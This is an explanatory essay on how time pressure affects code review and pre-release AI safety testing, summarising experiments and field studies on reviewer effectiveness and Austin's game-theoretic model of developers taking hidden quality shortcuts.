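# How deadline pressure changes safety review in AI-assisted software development

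## Code review, release testing and what time pressure means

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into the team's shared code. Companies that build AI models also do safety testing before they release a new model, checking it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving users. Both checks take time, and both come late in the work, when the least time is usually left. AI now writes much of the code that reviewers have to read, which adds to their work, but it can also do some of the checking, which may reduce it.

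### The path of a code change

Suppose an online shop adds up its delivery charges wrongly, and a developer sets out to fix it. She edits a private copy of the code and writes a short test that will fail if the error ever comes back. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps, may do some or all of this for her. She then submits a pull request, a package that holds the changed lines and a description of what they are for. (Some companies call it a diff.)

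Automated tests run next, or while she is still working. Google Cloud lists several kinds in its published account of how it handles changes. Some check single pieces of code, and others check several pieces working together. Static analysis looks for known bad patterns without running the program, and fuzzing feeds the program random inputs to see what breaks. The results go to the human reviewer along with the code.

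The reviewer compares the changed lines with the old ones and comments on them. The author replies or revises the code until the reviewer is satisfied. Google's book on software engineering describes three approvals that a change needs. Another engineer has to agree that the code does what its author says and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the code has to accept the change, and someone qualified in the programming language has to confirm that it follows the usual conventions. In most reviews, one person gives all three approvals. If the author alters the code substantially after approval, the approval lapses. Otherwise, the tests run once more and the change merges into the shared code.

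Before the change reaches customers, Google Cloud runs large tests that would take too long during review. It then releases the change in waves, starting with a few machines and comparing them with machines that don't have the change. This usually takes about a week. A release gate is a check that a change must pass before it can ship, and an escaped defect is a defect that gets through every check and reaches users.

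*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined records of about nine million changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, changes usually had one reviewer, and the median review finished in less than four hours. Developers spent a median of 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Earlier studies of AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS found median approval times between 15 and 24 hours. All these figures predate coding agents, so they describe the review of code written by people.

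Review is also the easiest step to shorten without anyone noticing. A failed test is visible, but an approval looks the same on the pull request whether the reviewer spent thirty seconds or an hour on it.

### What review is for

Code review does more than find defects. Bird and Bacchelli, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people had for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than expected. They also spread knowledge between colleagues, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. Sadowski and colleagues found something similar at Google. Of the 44 developers they surveyed about a recent change, only two said that the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 called code review valuable.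 An early employee told them that Google had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand.

Security is another reason to have a second reader. Google Cloud requires someone other than the author to review and approve code before it enters production, which protects customers against an employee who wants to add something harmful to the product. A reviewer who approves code without reading it formally meets the requirement but doesn't provide that protection.

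AI review can also affect accountability. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) describes review between colleagues as something like a social contract, in which engineers answer to their team for the quality of the code. When an AI system did the reviewing, engineers still felt responsible to their own standards, but no longer to each other. Some respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code because of legal exposure, and a tool cannot bear responsibility for what it approves.

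A count of missed defects measures only part of what a team loses when it rushes review. The team can also stop understanding its own code, and months can pass before anyone notices.

### Testing a model before release

A reviewer can read every line of a pull request, but testers have to run an AI model and watch what it does, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, which nobody can read like code. Google's developers were committing about 20,000 changes, most of them tiny, on an average workday in the period that Sadowski and colleagues studied. A company releases a major model far less often, and each decision covers the whole model. Testing produces a judgement about risk, which managers then have to weigh against the launch. Evidence about hurried code review may therefore be of little use for understanding hurried safety testing, and the older research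 on time pressure in software is nearly all about ordinary programs.

A single launch date can shorten both code review and release testing, because a new AI product needs finished code and a tested model by the same day. If training or programming takes longer than planned and the date doesn't move, only the remaining time is left for these checks. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) collected 102 papers on the subject and found that more of them addressed quality assurance than any other phase of the work. They suggest this is because quality assurance comes last, just before the most critical deadlines.

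The two checks also depend on each other. The programs that run and score safety tests are software, and they need code review like any other. A mistake that reviewers miss could make a dangerous model look safe.

### How researchers measure time pressure

A person or team is under time pressure when they have less time than the task seems to need. Psychologists treat time pressure as a perception, and *What do we know about time pressure in software development?* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) defines it as experiencing time as scarce in relation to the demands of the task. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires.

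The other approach looks at the schedule and ignores how anyone feels. Schedule compression is the share of the estimated time that somebody has cut. Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003), in *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, calculated it in this way:

compression = (estimated time − agreed time) ÷ estimated time

The estimated time is how long the team thinks the job needs, and the agreed time is the shorter period it gets. A job estimated at ten months and agreed at eight has a compression of (10 − 8) ÷ 10 = 0.2. If the agreed time is five months, the compression is 0.5. Some cost models instead use the ratio of actual to estimated schedule, which would be 0.8 for the eight-month schedule, so a lower number in those models means more pressure.

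The two measures can give different results. A team that padded its estimate by two months can have a compression of 0.2 and feel no pressure, while a team that guessed far too low can have a compression of zero and work every weekend. The formula assumes the estimate is correct, which is a weakness because Kuutila and colleagues found that poor estimates are a common cause of time pressure.

It also treats the amount of work as fixed. Nan and colleagues wrote that pressure on developers usually comes from a changed schedule rather than a changed workload, which was a fair assumption in 2003. But a reviewer might set aside ten hours a week for 20 pull requests that take half an hour each. If coding agents raise the number to 25, she needs 12.5 hours and still has ten, and (12.5 − 10) ÷ 12.5 is again 0.2. She is as short of time as the team that lost two months out of ten, although nobody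 has moved a deadline.

### Whether some pressure helps

According to Parkinson's law, work expands to fill the time available, so a tighter schedule should make people more productive. Research on stress suggests that it makes them less productive. The inverted-U model combines these views, with performance rising with pressure up to a point and then falling. The usual support for this model is the Yerkes–Dodson law, which relates performance to arousal and goes back to experiments on mice in 1908. *The curvilinear relationship between work pressure and momentary task performance* argues that people at work are apathetic when they have very little to activate them, so some added pressure helps. But pressure also drains energy, and eventually this outweighs the benefit.

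Nan and colleagues looked for this curve in projects that one large IT firm ran between 1984 and 1994. Projects finished soonest at a compression of about 0.55 and took the least labour at about 0.74, with results getting worse on either side. It would be unwise to read the first figure as advice to finish a ten-month job quickly by allowing four and a half months for it, and the researchers themselves point to their small sample. They also found no significant effect on quality, but they measured quality by how few defects later tests found for the size of the program. If pressure made those tests hastier, they would have found fewer defects, and the software would have scored as better.

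The inverted-U curve also has general problems. Lohan, Acton and Conboy (2014), writing about software teams, called it widely accepted but noted that it had no agreed theory of time pressure to support it. *Mitigating work conditions that can inhibit learning from errors* reports an inverted U, but the researchers looked for it only after they failed to find the linear effect they had predicted. *The nonlinear effect of time pressure on innovation performance* reports a J-shaped curve, with no clear effect at low pressure and a positive one at high pressure. Unless a theory predicts where the peak lies, almost any result can fit somewhere on an inverted U.

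The level of pressure at which people work fastest may not be the level at which they work most carefully. Psychologists have long observed that faster decisions tend to be less accurate, and most of the better studies that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed report higher productivity but lower quality. A code reviewer under deadline pressure could therefore be approving more pull requests than ever when she is missing the most problems.

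The kind of pressure may matter as well as the amount. Stress researchers separate challenges, which people see as a chance to achieve something, from hindrances, which only get in their way. Kuutila and colleagues give examples from one questionnaire, which counts an urgent need for the team's work to succeed as a challenge, and constant switching between tasks or a schedule nobody could meet as a hindrance. They also cite a finding by Lohan and colleagues that software teams made better decisions when they found the pressure stimulating or enjoyable. When teams found it annoying or discouraging, it seemed to make no difference to their decisions.

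*The Challenge–Hindrance–Threat Appraisal Framework and the Differential Effects on Employees’ Work Well-Being* notes that researchers usually classify time pressure as a challenge. *The essential impact of stress appraisals on work engagement* argues against classifying demands in advance, because one person can experience the same demand as a challenge and a hindrance at once. This seems right for software, where a team can be excited about a launch while knowing that the deadline is impossible.

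### Where the pressure comes from

The classic source of time pressure is a fixed date, which may come from a contract or a public announcement. The compression formula suits this case best. Kuutila and colleagues found that letting the earlier stages of a project slip does not relieve the pressure if the final deadline stays the same. The delay leaves less time for the last stages, where the checks take place.

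Nobody at the company agreed to a competitor's launch date, and managers may learn of it when testing is already under way, or only guess at it. No contract forces them to match it, so the pressure depends a good deal on how much they value being first.

A growing workload can put reviewers under time pressure even without a deadline, and this pressure doesn't end with a launch. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 there. Developers described pressure from the number of pull requests, from their authors waiting for approval, and from managers who expected AI to speed everything up. One developer mentioned a need to merge three pull requests a week. Interviewees also described more switching between tasks, one of the hindrances listed above.

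### The automation claim

Some claim that automated checks let a company spend less time on review or testing without losing rigour. OpenAI has made a claim like this about testing its models. Monperrus (2026) makes the strongest version of the claim for code. *The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents can now serve every goal of review more cheaply than people can, and that human approval should remain only for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. It is a position paper that draws on existing studies and adds no new experiment. Monperrus expects time pressure to turn human review into a formality as agents write more code, which is one of his reasons for wanting to replace it.

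This leaves open whether time pressure weakens review, whether automation can prevent that if so, and which safeguards still work as a deadline approaches. Few studies measure deadlines, AI-generated code and the quality of review together. Nan and colleagues measured deadlines, but decades before AI wrote much code. Newman and colleagues asked developers about AI-generated code and pressure, but did not count the defects those developers had missed in review.

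## Experiments on testers and reviewers under time pressure

Suppose a pull request contains ten defects. A reviewer who spends two unhurried hours on it finds six, while a reviewer who has only one hour finds four. Under time pressure, review effectiveness (the share of defects found) falls from 60% to 40%, but review efficiency (the number of defects found per hour) rises from three to four.

The hurried review saved one hour but let two extra defects through, so it saves time overall only if those defects together take less than an hour to deal with later. That is plausible for misspelt buttons but not for a security hole in the login page. Defects per hour doesn't account for this later work, so a manager who tracks it will conclude that the deadline helped the team in either case.

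Reviewers would probably find more defects per hour under a deadline even if feeling rushed had no effect on them. People tend to find the obvious defects early, so stopping sooner raises the average. A good experiment has to separate the effect of having less time from any effect of feeling rushed.

The same trade-off appears in data on code-reading speed. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) cite Kemerer and Paulk, who found that reviewers reading fewer than 200 lines an hour caught 56% to 66% of the defects, while those reading more than 800 caught 29% to 33%. If the code has one defect in every 100 lines, a reviewer who reads 200 lines in an hour encounters two defects and catches about 1.2 of them. At 800 lines an hour, she encounters eight and catches about 2.5, so she finds twice as many but misses nearly seven times as many. These figures come from developers' records of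 reviewing their own work. Nobody assigned the reading speeds, so the faster reviewers may also have been less careful.

### A review in which every minute cost points

Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, ran a controlled experiment on a task similar to code review. Their subjects reviewed requirements, the written description of what a program should do. The experiment measured time pressure and review quality but did not involve AI-generated code.

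The subjects were 54 students on a software engineering course at Aalto University in Finland. They worked on two specifications, one for a cash machine and one for an online shop. The study used a crossover design, in which one group worked under time pressure on the cash machine and without it on the shop, and the other group did the reverse. It collected 97 of a possible 108 observations. For each specification, the students wrote test cases, which describe what to try on the finished program and what should happen. They also listed defects in the specification, such as contradictory rules or a missing rule for when the cash machine runs out of money.

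The researchers decided against a fixed time limit, because a limit that squeezes a slow worker can leave a fast one with time to spare. They also decided against simply asking people to hurry, since people can ignore that. Instead they multiplied each hurried student's score by a number that fell with every minute:

multiplier = 1.8 − 0.02 × (minutes − 5)

The time adjustment applied between 5 and 85 minutes. A student who finished in 45 minutes kept her score unchanged, while one who took 65 minutes kept 60% of it. The extra 20 minutes improved her final score only if they raised her unadjusted score by more than two thirds. The stakes were low, as the whole exercise counted for 3.6% of the course total.

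On a standard workload questionnaire, students in the hurried condition reported feeling much more rushed than those in the other condition. They also finished sooner, taking about 44 minutes for both tasks together, compared with a little over an hour, as calculated from the averages.

| Average result | Under time pressure | Without time pressure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 | −0.194 |
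| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.33 | 0.650 |
| Test-case score | 23.61 | 23.50 | 0.020 |
| Test-case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 | 1.279 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Pressure had a medium effect on efficiency in review and a large one in writing test cases, and both effects were statistically significant. The differences in effectiveness were not significant. The students did not report significantly more frustration or less motivation under pressure. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that managers could use moderate pressure for limited periods to speed up well-structured, straightforward tasks.

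### How much weight the null result can carry

The hurried students in this experiment found 9% fewer defects. The difference is not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time if pressure had no effect. But the experiment doesn't show that hurried reviewers find as many defects as unhurried ones. The 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.593 to 0.204, which is consistent with anything from a serious loss to a small gain, and Mäntylä and colleagues call the result inconclusive. By a rough conversion, the bottom of that range is a loss of about 1.4 defects per student, or nearly 30%.

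The sample was too small to settle whether time pressure reduced the number of defects found. With about 48 observations in each condition, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if d is about 0.57, nearly three times what the researchers observed. Their main tests also treated the two sets of results as though they came from different people, instead of comparing each student with herself, as a crossover design allows. A further analysis that took account of the specification gave a p-value of 0.068 for the effect of pressure on defects found, much closer to the usual threshold of 0.05. The loss appeared only with the cash machine specification, which every student reviewed first, so the cause could be the specification itself or the newness of the task.

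The students got credit for each defect they found, regardless of its severity. A student who listed four trivial omissions scored higher than one who found a single contradiction that would have let customers withdraw other people's money, although the second student is more valuable in code review. Mäntylä and colleagues say that time pressure suits tasks that reward quantity better than complex tasks that need top quality, such as programming an encryption algorithm.

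The subjects differed from working reviewers too. 69% of the observations came from students who had never reviewed requirements before the course's practice assignment. The subjects worked for about an hour and had little to lose. The researchers believe professionals would have given the same overall result, but they say the experiment cannot show how pressure affects reviewers over a longer period.

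I would put more weight on a different finding, if only because it suggests a mechanism.

 

Across all the students, those who spent longer found more defects (a correlation of 0.43), but how rushed they felt was unrelated to how many they found. Mäntylä and colleagues infer that hurried people miss defects because they stop sooner, not because pressure makes them less observant. The analysis was exploratory, and the more diligent students may have both stayed longer and found more defects. If the inference is right, making reviewers feel calmer would help little unless they also got more time.

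### Whether hurried testers only confirm that the software works

Time pressure could also change what people look for, and a count of defects might not show it. In one psychology experiment, criminal investigators under time pressure stuck more closely to their first theory of a case when they judged witnesses' statements. A hurried tester might show a similar confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, by checking that a program meets its specification and never trying to break it.

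In 2015, 42 master's students on a software testing course at the University of Oulu, also in Finland, took part in an experiment on time pressure. They designed test cases on paper for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. Students in a pilot had needed 45 minutes on average, so the researchers gave one group 30 minutes, with repeated reminders of the time left, and the other group 60 minutes with no reminders.

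The researchers sorted the test cases by whether the specification already covered them. If a specification says that a phone number field rejects letters, a test that types letters into it is consistent, because it checks a stated rule. If the specification mentions only digits, a test that types a plus sign for an international number is inconsistent, because the tester had to think of it herself. The measure of bias was

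z = c ÷ C − ic ÷ IC

where c and ic are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests a student designed, and C and IC are the numbers the researchers thought possible, 18 and 50. A student with nine consistent tests and five inconsistent ones scores 9/18 − 5/50 = 0.4. Zero means no bias, and a positive score means that she covered more of what the specification said than of what it left out.

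Every student's bias score was above zero, but the hurried group was no more biased than the unhurried group, and its average score was slightly lower. The hurried students designed 174 usable tests and the unhurried students 197. Nearly all of the difference was in consistent tests, of which the unhurried group wrote 21 more, so the extra half hour produced almost no additional attempts to break the software.

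This is weak evidence that pressure is harmless, because both groups wrote few inconsistent tests, although their teachers had encouraged such tests in every lecture. A deadline could stop an experienced tester from trying strange inputs as usual, but most of these students had not yet formed that habit. More than 80% of them had less than six months' experience of testing, and the researchers suspect that a complex, unfamiliar application made even the full hour feel short. They also accept that a larger sample might reveal an effect.

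A code reviewer who reads the author's description of a pull request is in a similar position to the participants in the Oulu experiment, although the experiment didn't measure code review or AI-generated code. Checking the code against that description takes less time than asking what the author forgot, but the Oulu results suggest that extra time alone may not make people ask.

### Five hurried testers against one unhurried tester

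Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students test jEdit, a text editor that contained both real defects and ones the researchers had planted. In the first year, 79 students tested a set of features in a supervised two-hour session. In the second year, 51 students tested the same features on their own for as long as they wanted, and reported spending 9.87 hours on average.

Hurried students found 7.58 defects on average, a third fewer than the 11.28 found by unhurried students. The hurried students worked for a fifth of the time, so they found more than three times as many defects per hour (3.79 against 1.14). The loss of effectiveness was large (d = −0.95), unlike in the requirements experiment.

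Mäntylä and Itkonen then asked how best to use ten hours of testing. They combined the defect lists of randomly chosen students, counting each defect once, and repeated this for 10,000 random orderings. Five hurried students, using ten hours in total, found 19.32 defects on average, 71% more than one unhurried student found in 9.87 hours. Even two hurried students, using four hours in total, found slightly more defects than the unhurried student.

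The 71% figure comes from comparing five people with one, and different people notice different defects. The study had no group of students who each tested for about two hours without feeling rushed, so it could not isolate the effect of pressure. The researchers offer several other explanations. People stop noticing problems in something they have looked at for hours, so five fresh testers have an advantage. The unhurried students may also have kept testing long after they stopped finding defects, because nobody had told them when to stop.

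An older study by Biffl and Halling, which Mäntylä and Itkonen discuss, gives some idea of what happens without real pressure. One person who read a requirements document for six hours found 21% of the defects, and three people who each read for two hours found 22.5% between them, so splitting the hours hardly mattered. The small difference could mean that pressure explains much of the gain with jEdit, as Mäntylä and Itkonen are inclined to think, but the tasks were too different to be sure.

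The jEdit testers were not randomly assigned to the two groups either. The groups came from different years, and 43% of the unhurried students had worked as testers, compared with 21% of the hurried ones. The unhurried students also reported their own hours, so their efficiency figures depend on how accurately they remembered the time they spent.

Five testers also create work for whoever reads their reports. To account for this, Mäntylä and Itkonen used the F-score, a measure that balances effectiveness (E) against validity (V), the share of reports that describe a real defect:

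F = 2 × E × V ÷ (E + V)

A hurried student's reports were more often valid than an unhurried one's, 82% against 73%, so there was no sign that hurrying made students careless. However, duplicate reports can reduce the advantage of using several hurried students instead of one unhurried student. If sorting duplicates takes no effort, five hurried students score 47% and one unhurried student scores 32%. If each duplicate is as much trouble as a false report, the five students' score falls to 38%. Doubling both groups then reverses the result, with ten hurried students scoring 35% and two unhurried students 39%.

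The experiment is encouraging for teams that can add people. But in the years Sadowski and colleagues studied, a change at Google usually had one reviewer, and a deadline that halves that reviewer's time doesn't add four more reviewers to compensate. The drop from 11.28 defects to 7.58 better represents what is lost in that case.

### What the wider research adds

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers, including these experiments and studies of company projects. Few of the papers measured outcomes and tested them statistically. Of those that did, seven found that time pressure raised efficiency, two found that it lowered efficiency, and two found that efficiency rose and then fell as pressure increased. Nine found lower quality under pressure and three found higher quality.

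The nine papers include the requirements review experiment, despite its null result, because Kuutila and colleagues recorded the direction of each result whatever its p-value. They therefore counted 4.32 defects against 4.77 as a loss of quality. This is reasonable to a point, since many studies that each fall just short of significance in the same direction can together be good evidence. But a count gives a doubtful result the same weight as a clear one, and it can put a single paper on both sides. The 2014 experiment is among the nine for its defect counts and among the three for its test-case scores, where the hurried students did very slightly better. Still, seven of the nine papers report at least one statistically significant loss of quality, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on the weak results.

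The size of the cut in time may explain the rest of the difference. The students who reviewed requirements lost about a third of their time and found 9% fewer defects. The jEdit testers had 80% less time than the unhurried group and found 33% fewer. Both results fit a pattern in which people find slightly fewer defects with each additional minute. If so, a small cut in time would make them miss only a few more defects, too few for a small experiment to detect, while a large cut would make them miss many. Kuutila and colleagues likewise suspect that quality falls because people have less time or use less of it.

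They also point out that these studies conflict with the models companies use to plan projects. Most of the studies found that people work more efficiently under pressure, while most of the models assume that a compressed schedule increases total effort. One explanation is that an experiment ends when the students hand in their work, so it leaves out the hours a company later spends on maintenance to repair what a hurried reviewer missed.

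#### Which tasks suffer most

Time pressure doesn't speed up every kind of work. In an experiment by Topi and colleagues on writing database queries, people with less time produced no more correct answers per minute, and on the simple tasks they got significantly fewer right. Mäntylä and Itkonen suggest that this is because writing a query is problem solving, whereas testing is a search. People can search faster if they accept that they will miss things, but they can't easily choose to solve a problem faster.

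Kuutila and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about algorithms. They cite a case study at a telecom company that attributed 40% of all defects to time pressure, compared with 70% of defects in algorithms and 17% of missing or wrong functions. These figures are about how defects are introduced, not how well they are found.

Code review involves both kinds of work. Looking for a forgotten check or a misused variable is a search, which a reviewer can do by skimming. Deciding whether an unfamiliar algorithm gives the right answer in every case means solving much of the original problem again. If the distinction holds, time pressure will mainly reduce how many difficult mistakes a reviewer catches. She will still catch the routine ones, so the number of comments she leaves may look normal.

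An eye-tracking experiment in the same review had similar results. People choosing software to buy under time pressure focused on general matters and gave less attention to details. They also felt less confident and were keener to put off the decision. People who were under pressure and also had to justify their choice in writing searched for information best, which suggests that pressure does less damage when people know they will have to explain their choice.

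#### How knowledge changes the effect

Experience seems to protect people from the effects of time pressure, but the evidence is thin. In the requirements experiment, students with more work experience found more defects under pressure than without it (4.8 against 4.2), while those with less found fewer (4.1 against 5.1). The p-value for this difference was 0.08. Prior experience of reviewing showed the same pattern less clearly. Good grades did not help, as students with high and low marks both found fewer defects under pressure. Kuutila and colleagues cite a similar result from outside software, in which accounting professionals did better under time pressure and students did worse.

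The result of one software experiment in their review seems to conflict with this. Time pressure improved the time taken on maintenance tasks by 16% for people with little knowledge and by only 6% for people with more. But the review lists no result for the quality of the work. Beginners are slow, so they have more room to speed up, and they could easily gain the most speed while losing the most quality.

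### The missing experiment on AI-generated code

None of these experiments involved AI-generated code or put people under time pressure while they reviewed a colleague's pull request. Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that gave code reviewers a time limit, with or without AI-generated code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses time pressure on people who check AI output, but its evidence comes from a pathology experiment, which it notes is a different setting from software review.

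There are reasons to expect AI-generated code to make matters worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws untested hypotheses from what practitioners have written online. One is that reviewing such code is less efficient because reviewers have to reconstruct what it is meant to do, instead of checking it against an intention that the author can explain. If so, reviewers get less done in an hour than they used to. Experience may also give less protection, since an expert engineer can know very little about the particular code under review. Another hypothesis, by contrast, is that reviewers who distrust AI-generated code read it more deeply, which makes them slower but more effective. A deadline would presumably reduce that extra reading.

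Such a test would be difficult to run, partly because a shorter time limit may not cause stress. *A Multimodal Approach Combining Biometrics and Self-Report Instruments for Monitoring Stress* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers cut the time for a programming task from 20 minutes to 15 and detected no stress in the experienced programmers who took part. The researchers suggest combining time limits with other sources of stress. An experiment on review would also need code with known defects so that researchers could identify what the reviewers missed.

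Even a well-designed laboratory experiment would miss some of what reviewers do under time pressure at work. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), drawing on earlier research, describes reviewers who, when short of time, approve a change with a quick "looks good to me" or leave it unreviewed. The students who reviewed requirements or tested jEdit were at least trying to find defects, because that was the exercise.

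## Field studies of schedule pressure, and why developers take shortcuts

Company projects last months or years, so people can respond to a tight deadline in ways that a laboratory experiment leaves out. A manager can add staff, a team can negotiate a later date, and a developer can hide a problem that will surface only after release. Researchers have looked for the effects of schedule pressure in company records and open-source projects. Their studies all predate coding agents, and most infer time pressure rather than measure it directly.

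### Tight budgets and tight schedules

Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, measured how both pressures affected the time and labour that projects took, using records from an international technology firm with annual revenue of $25 billion. Simula's Norwegian summary, *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?*, gives the sample as 66 projects. Nan and Harter measured budget pressure as the percentage cut from the team's price, so a job priced at $1 million and sold to the customer for $900,000 had a budget pressure of 10%. They measured schedule pressure as the equivalent cut in time, or compression, as Nan, Harter and Thomas had in 2003. They adjusted the results for each project's size, complexity and quality and for the maturity of the team's methods.

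Budget pressure had the expected U-shaped effect. Budget cuts of up to about 10% were associated with less labour and faster delivery. There was no further gain between 10% and 25%, and beyond 25% performance fell more and more steeply. Schedule pressure had no measurable effect on labour or delivery time, which makes the 2003 study's ideal compression of about 0.55 seem even less reliable.

The null result for schedules may hide a benefit and a harm that other factors cancelled out. Nan and Harter thought, according to Simula, that poor relations with customers had wasted the gains from mild pressure, while good project management, such as adding people, had offset the harm from heavy pressure. A team whose only expert reviewer is short of time can't solve the problem so easily by adding people.

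The budget result has another possible explanation. Customers may bargain hardest over estimates that look padded, and a padded project would come in cheaply with or without pressure. The firm's efforts to keep bias out of its estimates make this less likely. More importantly for code review, Nan and Harter adjusted for quality but did not test whether pressure lowered it, so their results do not show whether the hurried projects contained more defects.

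*Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) describes a study by Cataldo of more than 200 projects at a company with offices around the world. In that study, time pressure and an uneven spread of staff across locations were the most significant sources of defects found during integration and testing. Cataldo counted defects but inferred time pressure from how much the number of completed tasks varied from month to month. A project that finishes ten tasks every month scores zero, while one that finishes two a month for five months and then 50 in the sixth scores high. That burst could be a rush to meet a deadline, or it could be the team repairing defects found late, in which case the defects caused the uneven workload.

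### When a hidden shortcut pays

Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, modeled how individual developers decide what to do when they run out of time, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts his example of developers who fell behind while installing software in a new manufacturing plant. They chose a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their part in it had become less obvious. They met their deadline, but the software failed a few months later, as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

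In the model, two developers work for the same manager, and each receives a task with a deadline. With probability p, a developer cannot meet her deadline without cutting quality. She knows whether this is true of her own deadline but not of her colleague's. The manager can see who is late but not who has taken a shortcut.

A developer with a realistic deadline simply does good work. One with an impossible deadline must either report a delay or take a shortcut and appear to be on time. Three costs matter to her:

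- C is the damage to her career if she is late and her colleague is not.
- Q1 is the cost to each developer, through the company's reputation, if one of them takes a shortcut.
- Q2 is the cost to each of them if both do.

In the model, C is larger than Q2, which is larger than Q1. She also loses nothing by being late if her colleague is late too, and the surprising result depends on this assumption.

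Suppose her colleague always reports delays honestly. If she does the same, she looks bad only when his deadline happens to be realistic, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If she takes a shortcut, her cost is Q1. Honesty is therefore at least as good for her when

p ≥ 1 − Q1 ÷ C

With C = 4, Q1 = 2 and Q2 = 3, the threshold is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. When 40% of deadlines are impossible, a developer loses 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 by reporting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut, so she takes the shortcut. When 60% are impossible, missed deadlines are common enough that missing one is less of a disgrace. She then loses only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 by reporting the delay, so she reports it.

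Slack, or spare time added to the estimate, is the usual way to protect quality because it makes fewer deadlines impossible. Below the threshold, developers in the model take a shortcut at every impossible deadline. Slack that lowers p from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts the share of tasks with a shortcut from 40% to 10%, but eliminating shortcuts takes enough slack to make every deadline realistic. But slack that lowers p from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share from zero to 40%, because lateness becomes rare enough to be embarrassing.

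Austin concludes that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting aggressive deadlines. As INFORMS explains his advice, a company should add slack to its planning estimates and give developers shorter deadlines that few of them regularly meet. The advice is less harsh than it sounds because the company isn't relying on anyone to meet the shorter deadlines.

But aggressive deadlines make honesty possible without guaranteeing it. If her colleague takes shortcuts, she will always be the only one who is late, so taking shortcuts is her better choice at every value of p. At p = 0.9, for example, her expected loss would be 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.8 if she reported a delay and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 if she joined him. The model assumes that developers who could settle on either habit will settle on the better one, but a team that already takes shortcuts has no reason to stop when its deadlines get tighter.

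Shape of Code's *A prisoner’s dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) points to a more direct remedy, which is for managers to lower C by ignoring missed deadlines when they decide promotions. In the example, the threshold falls to zero when C is 2. But developers might then always ask for more time. The post concludes that the analysis has no practical use because nobody can estimate its values. I think this is too harsh, because a manager who can't estimate C can still tell whether her team members are afraid to say they are late.

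### Two experiments with impossible deadlines

The model went untested for almost 20 years, until Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with students at a German university. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* reports the results. Both experiments used the costs in the example above. In the first, 48 students chose between high and low quality for points that they could exchange for money. In the second, 124 students wrote simple web pages. Each student played repeatedly with a partner and learned after every round whether the partner had delivered high or low quality.

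The last column below, calculated from the published counts, gives shortcuts as a share of all tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

| Experiment | Chance of an impossible deadline (p) | Shortcuts, as a share of impossible deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.4 | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 0.6 | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 0.75 | 44% | 33% |
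| Choices only | 0.9 | 21% | 19% |
| Web pages | 0.4 | 58% | 26% |
| Web pages | 0.5 | 45% | 24% |
| Web pages | 0.7 | 37% | 27% |
| Web pages | 0.9 | 40% | 36% |

Austin's model predicts no shortcuts once p reaches 0.5. In both experiments, students facing an impossible deadline did take fewer shortcuts when such deadlines were common, and Basten and colleagues conclude that time pressure helps people strive for quality. But the harm to customers depends on the total number of shortcuts. When students wrote web pages, raising p from 0.4 to 0.9 increased the share of all tasks with a shortcut from 26% to 36%, because there were twice as many impossible deadlines, even though each one was less likely to lead to a shortcut.

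The statistical support is also uneven. The main tests treated every decision as independent, although the 1,524 decisions in the first experiment came from only 48 people, each responding to a partner. When the researchers compared pairs of students, counting every round, the trend was significant only in the second half of the first experiment (p-value 0.023, against 0.105 in the first half). The web-page experiment showed no significant trend (p-value 0.173). The best evidence for the model therefore comes from that second half, when the students knew the game and had new partners. In that half, the pairs chose high quality almost every time at p = 0.9, but the researchers note that making 90% of deadlines impossible might be unworkable for a company.

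### If AI makes the shortcut cheaper

A developer with a coding agent can accept AI-generated code without reading it, a shortcut that Austin could not have considered in 2001. Nobody seems to have tested Austin's model with AI tools, so what follows is only reasoning from its assumptions.

If she believes the unread code is probably fine, she expects less harm from the shortcut, so Q1 falls. With C still at 4, lowering Q1 from 2 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and lowering it to 0.4 raises the threshold to 0.9. Honest reporting then occurs only where nearly every deadline is impossible. The model depends on what she believes about the code, whether or not she is right.

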